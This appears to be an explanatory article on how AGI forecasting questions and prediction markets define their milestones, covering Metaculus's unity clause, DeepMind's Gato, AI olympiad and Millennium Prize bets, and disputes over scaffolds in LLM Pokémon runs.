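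The clause can't sensibly exclude all tools, because a code interpreter and a search engine are separate pieces of software too, and it would be odd if giving a general model a calculator made it less general. The phrase "specialized to tasks like the above" suggests excluding only systems that use tools specialised to one of the tests. A language model could then use a code interpreter, but it should fail if it calls a program that people wrote to play Montezuma's Revenge.

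A pathfinder falls somewhere in between. If the model chooses each destination and the pathfinder only works out the steps, the model still does the exploring but not the steering, which appears to be the hardest part of this game for language models.

A model might instead write the game-playing program itself, after looking at the screen and trying the controls. Its program might be identical to the human-made one, so the two cases are equivalent under the architectural reading. They are very different under the generality reading, because a model that can write a program to play one unfamiliar game can probably do the same for another.

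If the model wrote the program in March and its developers shipped it with the product in April, anyone examining the April product would find a specialised part and would have to decide whether it was acceptable because the model wrote it. If the model trained a network to play instead of writing rules, that network's practice should count towards the 100 hours of play that question 3479 allows. Otherwise a system could evade the limit by having a separate network do the learning.

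According to Manifold's mirror of question 5121, the system must have "general robotic capabilities" of the type that would let it build the model car. A robot controller that could only fit together parts of this kit would not show general capabilities, whatever was directing it. A controller that can carry out instructions such as "pick up the small screw" in any workshop is more like a set of trained hands. The language model would also need to see the work through a camera to report on it. A model that only issued a list of instructions and waited for the controller to finish would probably not qualify.

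When a system is a team of copies of one network, the clause leaves unclear whether "single" applies to the network or to each running instance. Every copy has the same weights, but a thousand may run at once, each with its own notes. Since every copy is a generalist, the team is not a set of specialised sub-systems, and excluding it would mean excluding a system for running in several places. This changes if people give the copies different instructions. A copy that receives thirty pages of hand-written advice about Montezuma's Revenge is a specialist in practice, even though it has the same weights as the other copies.

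### Does passing the tests imply generality?

The fine-tuned model is the case people have argued about in most detail. In *AI Risk timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Colbourn (2026) argued that governments should set their deadline for a treaty at the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, and that this date was already close. He relied partly on forecasts from Metaculus. On 6 January 2026 a commenter, fergusq, objected that a system could pass every test in Metaculus's questions without being general or dangerous.

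The part of fergusq's argument that concerns the unity clause goes roughly like this:

1. The clause excludes only systems that consist of separable sub-systems.
2. A language model fine-tuned on several tests has no such sub-systems, because the same weights do all the work.
3. Someone could fine-tune GPT-5 to solve SAT problems and Winograd schemas and to play Montezuma's Revenge, and it could still explain its answers and describe its play.
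4. Training on those tests would help only with similar tasks, and would probably make the model worse at other things.
5. A system could therefore satisfy the clause without being general.

Premise 1 is the weakest because it leaves out the words "applicable to many problems". Colbourn quoted those words in reply, but fergusq didn't address them and instead gave more detail about why a network is not an assembly. Premise 3 covers only three of the four tests. It omits the Turing test, which fergusq had already accepted was not a narrow task. It is much harder to imagine a narrow system that can do well in an open conversation with a suspicious judge.

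Premise 4 is plausible, but GPT-5 could already do many things, and fine-tuning might make it somewhat worse at some of them without making it a narrow system. The example is a better illustration of a system with special training than of one that isn't general.

Still, fergusq was right that the clause has no rule about training. The author evidently knew how to restrict training, having done so for SAT exams in 3479, which makes it harder to read an unwritten restriction into the other tests. The game condition does limit practice, but as fergusq noted, developers could first train a model on very similar games and then give it less than 100 hours of the real one.

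fergusq also read the disclaimer about introspection as allowing the system to hallucinate its explanations and reports, which goes too far. A system's explanation of how it solved a problem might well be a plausible story told afterwards, as people's often are. But the examples require some accuracy, because a system that calls a skull a key has not identified the object.

Colbourn reasoned from the variety of the tests:

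1. The four tests are very different from one another.
2. One system has to pass them all, and it can't have been trained specifically for only those tasks.
3. Any system that managed this would be general enough to do many other tasks.
4. A system that resolves the question will therefore be general.

The second half of premise 2 is Colbourn's own interpretation. In the clause, "specialized" describes sub-systems, and a forecaster on the other side could reasonably refuse to extend it to the training of a whole network.

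Premise 3 is true of people. Someone who can do the mathematics, hold the conversation and learn the game can usually learn to file expenses too. Whether it is true of a network depends on how the network acquired its abilities, which is an empirical question.

Colbourn could drop premise 3 and rely on "applicable to many problems" as a requirement in its own right. This position is stronger, but passing the four tests would then not establish generality. Someone would have to check it separately, and the question provides no test for it. Colbourn also went well beyond the clause when he described the tests as covering nearly every kind of work that people do, including AI research, although none of the four involves research.

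By 7 January Colbourn had conceded that such a model was possible, but said nobody seemed to be building one. That is a reasonable practical defence. Fergusq had suspected that a laboratory might train a system on the tests to get media attention, but none is known to have done so since.

A trader in Manifold's exact-year market made much the same point as fergusq. After the creator listed question 5121's requirements, the trader was "pretty sure" that somebody could already pass such a test by fine-tuning existing models for it. The creator replied that a system would not count yet if it might qualify in principle but nobody had packaged it to meet the criteria.

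Fergusq complained more broadly that nobody can use the combined forecast in an argument if forecasters read the clause in different ways. He gave a second example, a Metaculus question about an AI that can build a programming system that can in turn build a speech-transcription system "from scratch". Some commenters think current models already meet this condition, since a model can write a training script of under 100 lines, run it on public recordings and get a mediocre transcriber. Others apparently take "from scratch" to require a new design. Both "unified" and "from scratch" have an undemanding literal meaning and a demanding one that many readers assume.

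There is a market on whether the demanding meaning will hold. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* will resolve according to whether its creator feels comfortable calling the system that settles question 5121 an AGI. The creator worried about "a rigid model" that can't create new capabilities for itself. The market gave a 76% chance that the question is too weak, but only a handful of people had traded in it, so the number reflects little more than their opinions.

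### Gato

In May 2022 the AI company DeepMind announced Gato, an actual system that raises the question of whether a single network can be broad without being general. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed et al., 2022) reports that one network, using the same weights for every task, could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm.

Gato is a transformer, the same kind of network as a language model. The researchers converted words, patches of images, button presses and the torques in a robot's joints into one sequence of tokens, or small units of data, and the network learned to predict the next token. It determined from the context whether that token should be a word or a movement. Gato had about 1.2 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as GPT-3, because a larger network would have been too slow to control a robot in real time.

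Gato learned its games by imitating recordings, not by trial and error. For most of the control tasks, the researchers first trained a separate specialist program and recorded what it did. For each of 51 standard Atari games, for example, they trained a specialist for 200 million steps and kept roughly 20,000 of its games. To show Gato which task to do, they normally began by giving it a recording of a person or program doing that task successfully.

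Reed and colleagues tested Gato on 604 tasks. On more than 450 of them, it scored more than half as high as the expert it had imitated, on a scale where random behaviour scores zero. It matched or beat the average human score on 23 Atari games, not including Montezuma's Revenge.

The results on unfamiliar tasks were weaker. The researchers had hoped that Gato could learn a new task from demonstrations in its input, but the demonstrations were too long to fit, so they fine-tuned it instead. In a test with new block shapes, Gato matched a specialist after 10 demonstrations and beat it with 100 to 1,000. The specialist had not practised on the new shapes, which makes the result less impressive.

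In an online discussion of *A Generalist Agent*, one participant called Gato "Sub-human-level AGI". A machine-learning researcher disagreed, and questioned whether Gato was any more general than a cloud drive containing all the specialist programs and a short script for choosing which one to run. The researcher argued that showing Gato an example of a task was equivalent to choosing a file from the drive, and that a person still had to fine-tune Gato for a new task, whereas even a weak AGI should know how to fine-tune itself.

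The critic's main evidence was about *transfer*, where learning one task helps with another. The critic argued that Reed and colleagues found little or no transfer whenever they looked for it, and that Gato did better at control tasks when they left out the text and images. If nothing carries over between tasks, putting them in one network saves storage space but doesn't make the system more general.

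Gato's defenders had two good replies. The first was that transfer should appear as networks grow, and a network with transfer would do things that no drive full of specialists could. The second was that the specialists aren't always available. Recordings might come from people, from programs that no longer exist, or from programs that work only in simulation because they need information a real robot doesn't have. The critic answered that fine-tuning the specialist closest to the new task achieved transfer with fewer resources.

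The evidence from 2022 favored the critic's view of Gato itself. The defenders' prediction about larger networks has held up better, at least for language. Current language models routinely follow instructions for tasks they weren't specifically trained on, so a fine-tuned GPT-5 is a less convincing example of a narrow system than Gato.

The cloud drive is the router from the table. The architectural reading of the unity clause rejects it and accepts Gato, even if the two perform equally well on every task. This reading leaves a loophole, because anyone with a set of specialists that the clause excludes could record their behaviour, train one network to imitate it, and present the result as unified. One reader of *A Generalist Agent* concluded, along similar lines, that once developers have specialised agents for hundreds or thousands of tasks, combining them in one model is fairly easy.

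Imitating a specialist would not let a system avoid the other conditions if whoever resolves question 3479 counts the specialist's play. A Gato-style specialist would use more than nine times the 21.6 million frames the question allows, even if each of its 200 million steps lasted only one frame.

Gato would also have had trouble with the reporting reading. It could chat and play Atari games, but the game recordings it learned from contained screens, actions and scores with no commentary, so they would not have taught it to connect what it was doing with what it said. The generality reading gives the least certain answer. Gato's six hundred tasks are "many problems" by any ordinary count, but specialist systems already existed for most of them.

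### What the text settles

The text clearly excludes a router over specialists built for the listed tests, and clearly allows a broadly trained single network, including a mixture of experts. It probably allows general tools. A resolver would have to decide the rest, and could reasonably treat generality as the aim of the clause and reporting as evidence of generality. The architectural reading fits the text least well, and Gato shows that it would admit the systems the clause was meant to exclude.

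Few current products resemble the bundle of narrow programs the author seems to have had in mind in 2020. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, it called the product "a unified system" and described a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them. That system would fail a strict architectural test, although both models were generalists. Coding agents that start sub-agents resemble the team of copies. Assistants with a search engine and a code interpreter are models with general tools, and robots that take spoken instructions often pair a language model with a separate controller.

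The first real dispute may well be over a model that writes its own game-playing program. Current models are far better at writing software than at playing Montezuma's Revenge from screenshots, so the obvious solution is for a model to write a program that reads the screen and presses the buttons. Whoever resolved the question would then have to decide whether the system had learned the game or had acquired a sub-system specialised to it.

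## What do other forecasts and bets say about tools, human help and cost?

Few other questions have anything like Metaculus's unity clause. Most leave the system's internal structure open and restrict something easier to observe: who has to say that the milestone happened, which tools the system may use, what people may do to help it, or how much anyone may spend.

### Who has to say so

Kalshi's market on OpenAI has the simplest rule, which leaves the decision to the company. The market pays out "If OpenAI announces that they have attained AGI" before the deadline, according to the copy on the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare's page *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* The rules don't define AGI, so traders would receive the same money whether OpenAI was describing one network, a router over twenty specialist models or ten thousand copies of one model. In April 2026 the market's odds of an announcement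 were 15% before 2027 and 44% before 2030.

Kalshi has a wider market on whether any company will announce that it has achieved AGI, with stricter rules about wording. According to Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, the company must explicitly state that it has achieved AGI, and "AGI-like" or "near-AGI" is not enough. In June 2026 traders gave a 64% chance of such an announcement before 2029. Polymarket's version for OpenAI accepts a statement from an official representative and also uses credible news reports.

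The remarks that followed GPT-6 Astra's release show that people can argue over how such markets should resolve without discussing how Astra works. Jensen Huang's remark shouldn't settle any of these markets, because he was speaking about another company's system. Greg Brockman's remark comes closer, since OpenAI's president is plausibly an official representative, but "for me personally" makes it sound like an opinion.

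An announcement market forecasts what a company will say, and a company may announce a milestone early for publicity or stay silent for legal reasons. The Information reported that Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in the following year, while Manifold's traders gave about even odds that AGI itself would arrive before 2036. Both forecasts could be right because they are about different events.

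Some bettors avoid the definition and bet on AI's economic effects instead. In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if real US GDP per person grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. At these odds, MacAskill's side breaks even on average if its chance of winning is 20%. Nobody will need to examine any software to settle the bet, but the result will be weak evidence of when capable AI arrives, since such AI could exist for years before the economy grew that fast.

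On Manifold, a market's creator usually decides how it resolves, which causes trouble when the creator leaves. The user who created *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, one of a series of markets running to 2048, later deleted their account. The market's description calls for a system that can "learn quickly, and learn from experience" but provides no test. A moderator, who disclosed heavy bets on No, asked traders which other market's definition to borrow. Candidates included a long, adversarial Turing test and the "drop-in remote worker", an AI that a company could employ in place of a person working from home. Some traders objected that such a worker could do its job without learning from experience.

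The description doesn't specify whether learning through a scaffold counts. A model whose weights never change can still get better at a job over a month if its scaffold saves notes and feeds them back. A company might see no difference between that system and an employee who learns, but a trader who thinks learning means a change in the model's weights would bet on No.

### Which tools, and how many parts

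Clauses about tools usually ban or allow one named thing. In a bet described in Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered even odds that at most one of several milestones would occur by the start of 2026. One milestone was for a "model/ensemble of models" to score above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator. Metaculus's AGI questions, by contrast, require one unified system and don't mention calculators.

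Markets on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, have some of the clearest tool rules. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, a market on the 2025 contest, banned internet access and kept the human time limit of two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each. It allowed unlimited computing power within that time. A trader asked whether the winner had to be "a singular AI", and the reply was that any AI system would count: "Many are already built out of multiple sub AIs, that still counts."

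Traders in that market also discussed whether an AI should get repeated tries. One pointed out that human contestants hand in a single answer, and hoped that an AI would not get credit for the best of several. Another replied that a system could try a billion times with formal proofs, which a computer can check, because all that mattered was solving the problem. With ordinary written proofs, the second trader said, it would get one try, since nobody would grade ten. Metaculus's programming test raises the same uncertainty, but here a checker can pick out a correct formal proof without human help.

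Manifold's *Open-Source AI model gets perfect IMO 2026 score?* has an explicit rule about scaffolds. The model must be open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained network, but "the scaffold it makes use of need not be open-source". The system may also use Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. The rule is clear, but it lets a company put an open-weight model inside a secret scaffold built for olympiad problems. Outsiders would then learn little from a win about what they could do with the model themselves. Traders gave Yes a 43% chance in April 2026.

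### What may be spent

Limits on cost are rarer, but the exact-year Manifold market that borrowed Metaculus's AGI definition has one. Its creator dropped the model-car task because the market concerns human-level intelligence "mentally, not physically", and made the drop-in remote worker the main standard. An AI that is both more expensive and slower than a person doesn't count. One that is more expensive but much faster, or slower but much cheaper, might count if businesses would commonly choose it over a person. A large team of sub-agents could therefore pass every test of ability and still not count because it costs too much to run.

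*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, sets out a bet between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. It lists ten tasks, ranging from following the plot of an unfamiliar film to making a Nobel-calibre discovery. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, as judged by a panel that both men accept. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, partly so that the bet wouldn't depend on advances in hardware.

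A single system doesn't have to do all ten tasks, and some tailoring to each task is fine, but the tasks "should not be performed by 10 completely separate systems". The judges would probably reject nine separate systems, or ten that shared only a trivial component, even though the wording literally allows both, because they have broad discretion and may consider how general the systems are. They would have much less reason to reject one model used in ten task-specific scaffolds.

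Marcus and Brundage suggest a limit of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task, so that nobody can win with "a completely bespoke system designed for a single task". An engineer could write many aids for one video game in ten weeks, but they wouldn't help much because the task is to learn "almost any new video game" within minutes or hours, and the engineer wouldn't know in advance which game would be chosen.

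The other restrictions apply to individual tasks. In the film task, the system may not read reviews. In the coding task, it must write 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and joining existing libraries doesn't count. Only the books, screenplays and scientific discoveries must come "with little or no human involvement", which is about as vague as "unaided machines" in some expert surveys.

A task can count even if nobody has attempted it, because the judges decide whether it was technically feasible within the budget. This avoids a problem with Metaculus's AGI questions, which may stay open because no company wants to build a model Ferrari. However, the judges may have to estimate the result of an experiment nobody ran.

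Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so he would break even with a 10/11 (about 91%) chance of winning. But both men promised to donate their stakes whatever the result, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance.

### Human help at the Mathematical Olympiad

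In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six IMO problems, scoring 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. People had first translated the problems into formal language, and the software took three days to solve one of them.

Translating a problem into formal language can help a system by giving away the answer. If a problem says "find all whole numbers with this property", the natural formal version is a statement to prove, such as "the numbers with this property are exactly the even ones". DeepMind's software had to find the answers itself, but a rule that merely allowed people to formalise the problems wouldn't have required that.

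Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote a rule that does. In 2021 he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, disagreed about whether an AI would win IMO gold by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more, and they staked reputation instead of money. If we take Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%, he would earn log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit of credit if an AI won gold by then, and Christiano would earn log₂(0.92/0.84), about an eighth of a bit, if none did.

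Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* is a large market on this disagreement. It resolves Yes if either man acknowledges that an AI has succeeded. Before the 2025 contest Christiano explained there how he would judge:

- **Translation.** People may formalise a problem in any reasonable way, provided that the formal version would give a human contestant no meaningful help. If the problem requires an answer as well as a proof, the AI must find it.
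- **Selection.** The system may generate many proofs and choose one by an automatic rule. A company may not make a hundred full attempts and report the one that won gold.
- **Preparation.** The software and the computers must exist before the contest, and someone must have chosen the settings. Nobody may adjust the system after seeing the problems.
- **Time.** Each day's three problems must take no more than four and a half hours.

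Under the selection rule, a hundred copies that each use 1% of a company's computing power count as one attempt, while a hundred runs that each use all of it count as a hundred. So Christiano defines the limits of a "system" by its total resources rather than by any particular network.

He also planned for missing information. Suppose a company reports solving one of the day's problems almost instantly and a second in two hours, but doesn't mention the third. He would assume that the company split its time evenly between the two harder problems, giving each 2.25 hours. The second solution would therefore count, though it wouldn't have if it had taken three hours.

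Yudkowsky and Christiano still disagreed about the deadline. Yudkowsky had mentioned "technical capability existing by end of 2025", while Christiano had been forecasting an AI built before the contest. Christiano thought a late-2025 attempt on the July problems would be a different event, and he would have given it about a 10% chance. He accepted that the market would probably resolve Yes if Yudkowsky claimed victory based on such an attempt.

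The results came too soon for the deadline to matter much. The exams took place on 15 and 16 July 2025, and on 19 July OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had scored 35 points, enough for gold. According to OpenAI, the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet. It read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, so nobody had to translate anything. Willison noted in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google's system had the same score and solved the same five problems.

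Google's system also worked in ordinary language, but Google DeepMind said it had given the model a collection of good solutions to other problems and general hints on how to approach IMO problems. A strict ban on task-specific scaffolds would rule out those hints, but Christiano's rules allow them, since people wrote them beforehand and human contestants get plenty of similar coaching.

By those rules, OpenAI's result looks like a win for Yudkowsky. It met the time limit and came within a week of the exams, soon enough that Christiano had promised to presume nobody had adjusted the system. The Manifold market jumped from 45% on 12 July to 93%, although at least one commenter thought the result didn't yet meet the bet's standards.

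Other questions treated the same gold medals very differently, mostly because of their rules about release. OpenAI called its system a research model and, according to Willison, did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) required that some outsiders could run the AI on the problems. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) was limited to open-source AI. Polymarket relied on the IMO Grand Challenge and the AI Mathematical Olympiad prize, which both require a publicly shared model.

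| Question | Clause that mattered | After the July 2025 results |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold's large market | Christiano or Yudkowsky must acknowledge success | 93% within days |
| Manifold's public-access market | Outsiders must be able to run the AI | Resolved No on 29 July 2025 |
| Metaculus's IMO question | The AI must be open-source | Still open in November 2025, with a median of August 2026 |
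| Polymarket's 2025 market | One of two outside bodies must demonstrate the win | Yes shares fell to a tenth of a cent |

The Metaculus question on the equivalent programming contest resolved sooner. In *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad*, qumeric (2022) asked about informatics, and the question resolved to 3 February 2025, the date of an OpenAI paper in which the model o3 reached gold level on the 2024 problems. Unlike an earlier OpenAI system, o3 did not need strategies that people wrote for the contest.

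The medals are a noisy measure. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far harder than any that a system had solved. The same systems might have missed gold with a slightly different set of problems.

In July 2026, AFP reported perfect IMO scores for systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu. According to a machine-written summary on Polymarket's site, no human intervened after the problems were released. That would rule out translation by people, but the summary is weak evidence. Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* kept the previous year's two sources, and in August traders put the chance of Yes at only 15% to 22%. Someone had earlier paid 82 cents for a Yes share, and may well have been right about what AI could do even if the market resolves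 No.

### Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution of each of seven famous problems. Forecasters ask in several ways whether AI will solve one. AI contributed to solutions to two of the problems between September and November 2026. For these problems, human help can mean anything from starting a program to having the main idea.

Some markets depend only on whether the Clay Mathematics Institute announces an award, whoever or whatever found the proof. Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* reproduces Kalshi's rules for one such market, where the odds of an award in June 2026 were 13% before 2028 and 58% before 2035. Awards are slow because, as Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* explains, a solution has to appear in a refereed journal or similar, and mathematicians then have at least two years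 to check it. A proof published in December 2026 therefore could not win before December 2028.

Manifold's questions require the AI itself to solve the problem, but they differ in how much human help they allow. *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2035?*, which stood at 50% in February 2026, allows people to design, train, fine-tune or prompt the model, but "no new mathematical insights may be added by people". A July 2025 copy of the same market barred "any human assistance during the solution process". The companion question, *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, allows designing, training and fine-tuning but leaves out prompting, probably by accident, since a language model does nothing until someone prompts it.

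Manifold's *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?* requires the AI to be "credited as the principal solver", and not merely as a tool for mathematicians. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and the result to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. In August 2025, the median forecast was August 2035.

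OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, announced on 8 September 2026, is the better candidate for all of these. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. Several mathematicians coordinated the agents without contributing as subject experts.

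The number of agents is probably not an obstacle. The 2035 market's criteria don't limit it, and the phrase "a single AI system" appears only in the background section. None of these markets limits cost either, though Marcus and Brundage might object to the estimated cost, which is ten times what they suggest for a task.

The coordinators are harder to classify. Restarting a stalled agent adds no mathematics, but telling a thousand agents to abandon one approach and pursue another might, even if the coordinator has never worked on fluids. The strict July 2025 wording would exclude both kinds of help, while the later wording would exclude only the second. Applying the later wording would require a record of what the coordinators told the agents.

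The source of the ideas is also disputed. According to Smithsonian Magazine, OpenAI began work on 1 September after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the problems. It later realised that the rumours were about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had made unpublished progress using language models. Live Science reported in September 2026 that Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of this work, and that OpenAI denies having seen the work. Under Manifold's rule, knowing the method would count as a mathematical insight, but knowing only that a problem can be solved would not.

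The headline of Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) names AI as the solver, but the summary beneath it credits "Mathematicians at OpenAI". Either could serve as evidence in the market about the "principal solver".

Kalshi's rules also leave it unclear whether this proof would count. They require a "positive proof as originally stated, not a counterexample or disproof". OpenAI showed that the equations can break down, which could be read as a disproof, but the official problem accepts a proof of breakdown as a solution. TVP World reports that OpenAI says it met two of the official conditions for such a proof. Kalshi would have to decide whether to treat the result as a positive proof or a disproof.

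The Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, is a much clearer case of shared work. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he had found a proof "working with Claude", Anthropic's model (quoted in Yates, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026). According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge directed the search himself, starting in an easier setting before moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. By his account, Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end of the proof. Alpöge's part in the search means the proof fails any rule against human insight, although Euronews credited AI alone in its headline, *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026).

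The order of recognition could therefore decide another Metaculus question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), which had 230 forecasters and a forecast of 38% in November 2025. If Navier–Stokes counts as the next problem, the case for Yes is strong. If the Riemann proof gets formal recognition first, forecasters will have to argue about whether "by AI" covers a mathematician and a model working together.

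No open forecasting question about AI and these problems is known to have resolved on the basis of the 2026 results. Orrery's *Resolution Risk* reports that a Polymarket market on whether anyone would solve one of the problems by the end of 2025 resolved No, but that deadline came before either proof. On 3 December 2026 the prizes for both were still unclaimed, and OpenAI had said it would not seek a prize.

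Manifold's 2035 market can resolve on a peer-reviewed paper or an "officially accepted CMI submission", but the second route doesn't seem to exist because the Clay Mathematics Institute (CMI) doesn't accept direct submissions. The market therefore seems to require a peer-reviewed paper. Alpöge released the Riemann proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code, and two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day, but there is no accompanying paper for a journal to review.

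## When did an AI first beat a Pokémon game, according to the markets?

Pokémon Red and Blue are two nearly identical role-playing games from the 1990s. The player catches and trains creatures, defeats eight gym leaders to win their badges, and finishes by beating four expert trainers (the Elite Four) and a Champion. An average person takes about 26 hours to finish. In 2025 language models began finishing these games, and traders had to decide which wins counted.

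Anthropic started the race in early 2025 by using Pokémon Red to show off its new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, broadcast the attempts on Twitch as Claude Plays Pokémon. On 28 March Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no connection to Google, launched Gemini Plays Pokémon, in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon Blue. Hershey said he had avoided building the strongest possible scaffold. Zhang wanted to see how far Gemini could get with the right tools, and asked viewers not to treat his stream as a benchmark.

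### The two scaffolds

| Part | Claude's scaffold in early 2025 | Gemini's scaffold by its second full run |
|---|---|---|
| Game-memory data | Location, items, badges and team, with walkable tiles marked on the screenshot | Similar data, with more detailed text labels |
| Map | None, apart from Claude's own notes | A text map of every tile seen so far, including where doors lead |
| Pathfinder | A program that walks to a chosen point on the current screen | A second Gemini instance that plans routes across the explored map |
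| Critic | A second model instance that reviews Claude's notes | A second Gemini instance that comments every 25 turns |
| Boulder puzzles | Nothing | A Gemini instance with instructions for these puzzles |

According to the blog post *Claude Plays Pokemon*, Claude's scaffold was a basic loop of screenshots and button presses with a few additions. Claude kept long-term notes in a file, and another model checked them for mistakes each time Claude condensed its history.

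The pathfinder was an ordinary program. Claude gave it coordinates on the game screen, and it calculated the shortest route and pressed the buttons. This helped Claude get round corners, but Claude still had to know which way to go, and on one attempt it spent 78 hours in a single cave.

Zhang's scaffold gave Gemini much more of the game as text. According to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the model struggled to read the Game Boy screen, so Zhang gave it the information it needed as text taken from the game's memory. He removed the images for part of the game, and Gemini played about as well without them.

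The map started blank and filled in as the character explored. It recorded each tile's type, such as water or grass, and the scaffold also showed Gemini which tiles it could currently reach. Zhang defended the map on his project page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), by saying that people build mental maps as they play and current models can't.

Gemini's pathfinder was a sub-agent that found routes by simulating a search algorithm in its own reasoning, not by running a program. A commenter on *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (2025) argued that it was still far more powerful than Claude's tool, because it could plan a trip halfway across an explored map, while Claude's could only plan as far as the edge of the screen. On a return visit, Gemini might get through a maze in one or two turns that took Claude all day.

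The critic suggested what to do next from its memory of the game, and its suggestions were often wrong. The boulder agent was for Victory Road, a cave near the end of the game where the player has to push boulders onto switches. Its prompt explained how boulders move, and the agent worked out a sequence of pushes. According to Google, Gemini had written most of the prompts for the pathfinder and the boulder agent.

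### What the market required

A Manifold user called Sketchy created *Will an LLM become a Pokèmon Master by the end of 2025?* (2025). The question required a large language model (LLM) to win every badge in one of the main Pokémon games and beat the Elite Four and the rival. The rules allowed unlimited attempts, custom prompts and files of notes, but not training the model specifically on Pokémon or other video games.

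Two further conditions caused most of the argument. One banned mid-run help with a specific thing the model was stuck on. General tweaks were allowed if the model could then finish the whole game without more changes. On 3 March 2025, Sketchy confirmed that adjustments must not hint at how to get past a particular obstacle.

The other condition allowed only "minimal non-LLM programmatic assistance". Sketchy thought Claude's pathfinder was already "a little bit cheating" and wrote that something "roughly twice as bad would maybe start to not count".

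"Twice as bad" could refer to hours saved, obstacles removed or something else, and the words "roughly", "maybe" and "start to" make the condition even less precise. The condition also covered only ordinary programs, so Claude's simple pathfinder counted towards the limit but Gemini's stronger one, a language model, did not.

### The win that didn't count

Gemini beat Pokémon Blue on 2 May 2025, after 813 hours and roughly 106,500 actions. It was the first language model to finish the game, but Zhang had been building the scaffold throughout the run. The pathfinder he added on 14 April got Gemini through a maze in the hideout of Team Rocket, the game's villains. He added the boulder agent when Gemini had solved two of the four puzzles in Victory Road and was making slow progress on the others.

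Julian Bradshaw, a trader, reported the win to the market the same day and argued that it shouldn't count, citing the boulder agent in particular. Sketchy agreed that the run was "significantly over the boundary of mid-game tweaks" but thought the map was probably acceptable.

That ruling was straightforward, because a sub-agent for boulder puzzles, added partway through those puzzles, is help with a specific obstacle. The pathfinder is a harder case, because it was useful everywhere even though it was added in time for one maze.

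Zhang had also told Gemini to talk to a villain twice to get a key, because a bug in the original game made this necessary. He described this as the only exception to his rule against specific hints. But *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* reports that he also tried telling Gemini directly to stay on one floor of the hideout and solve its maze. Gemini left the floor anyway.

### The win that did

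Zhang began a new run on 17 May and restarted it on 22 May to coincide with the start of a new Claude stream. He promised not to intervene unless a limitation of the system left Gemini completely stuck, in which case he would fix the problem and start again. This time the system included the boulder agent from the start.

On 4 June Sketchy considered objections to this run. Sketchy reasoned that the rules had never barred game-specific scaffolding, and that the model still had to "drive itself" in Zhang's design. Sketchy called the boulder agent "the worst part" but accepted it because it had been there from the start and a language model was still making the decisions. Sketchy would have viewed an ordinary program that solved the puzzles differently.

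A trader called jack first thought the scaffold gave too much help overall, but then accepted that the limit covered only ordinary programs. On that reading, the map stood out. Both traders saw arguments either way, but Sketchy leaned towards allowing it. Sketchy then tried to give a definitive answer, saying that the current setup would count, though it was "on the edge", and that any further help would face scepticism.

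By then Zhang had made two changes during the run. One made the character wait when somebody walked into its path. The other corrected the scaffold, which had been treating certain trees as impassable when Gemini could cut them down. Zhang considered the first a convenience and the second a bug fix. Sketchy ruled that both were acceptable, although Zhang's own policy was to restart after any necessary fix.

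These changes suggest that Sketchy cared about the purpose of a change as well as its timing. The boulder agent gave the model strategy, while correcting false information about a tree did not.

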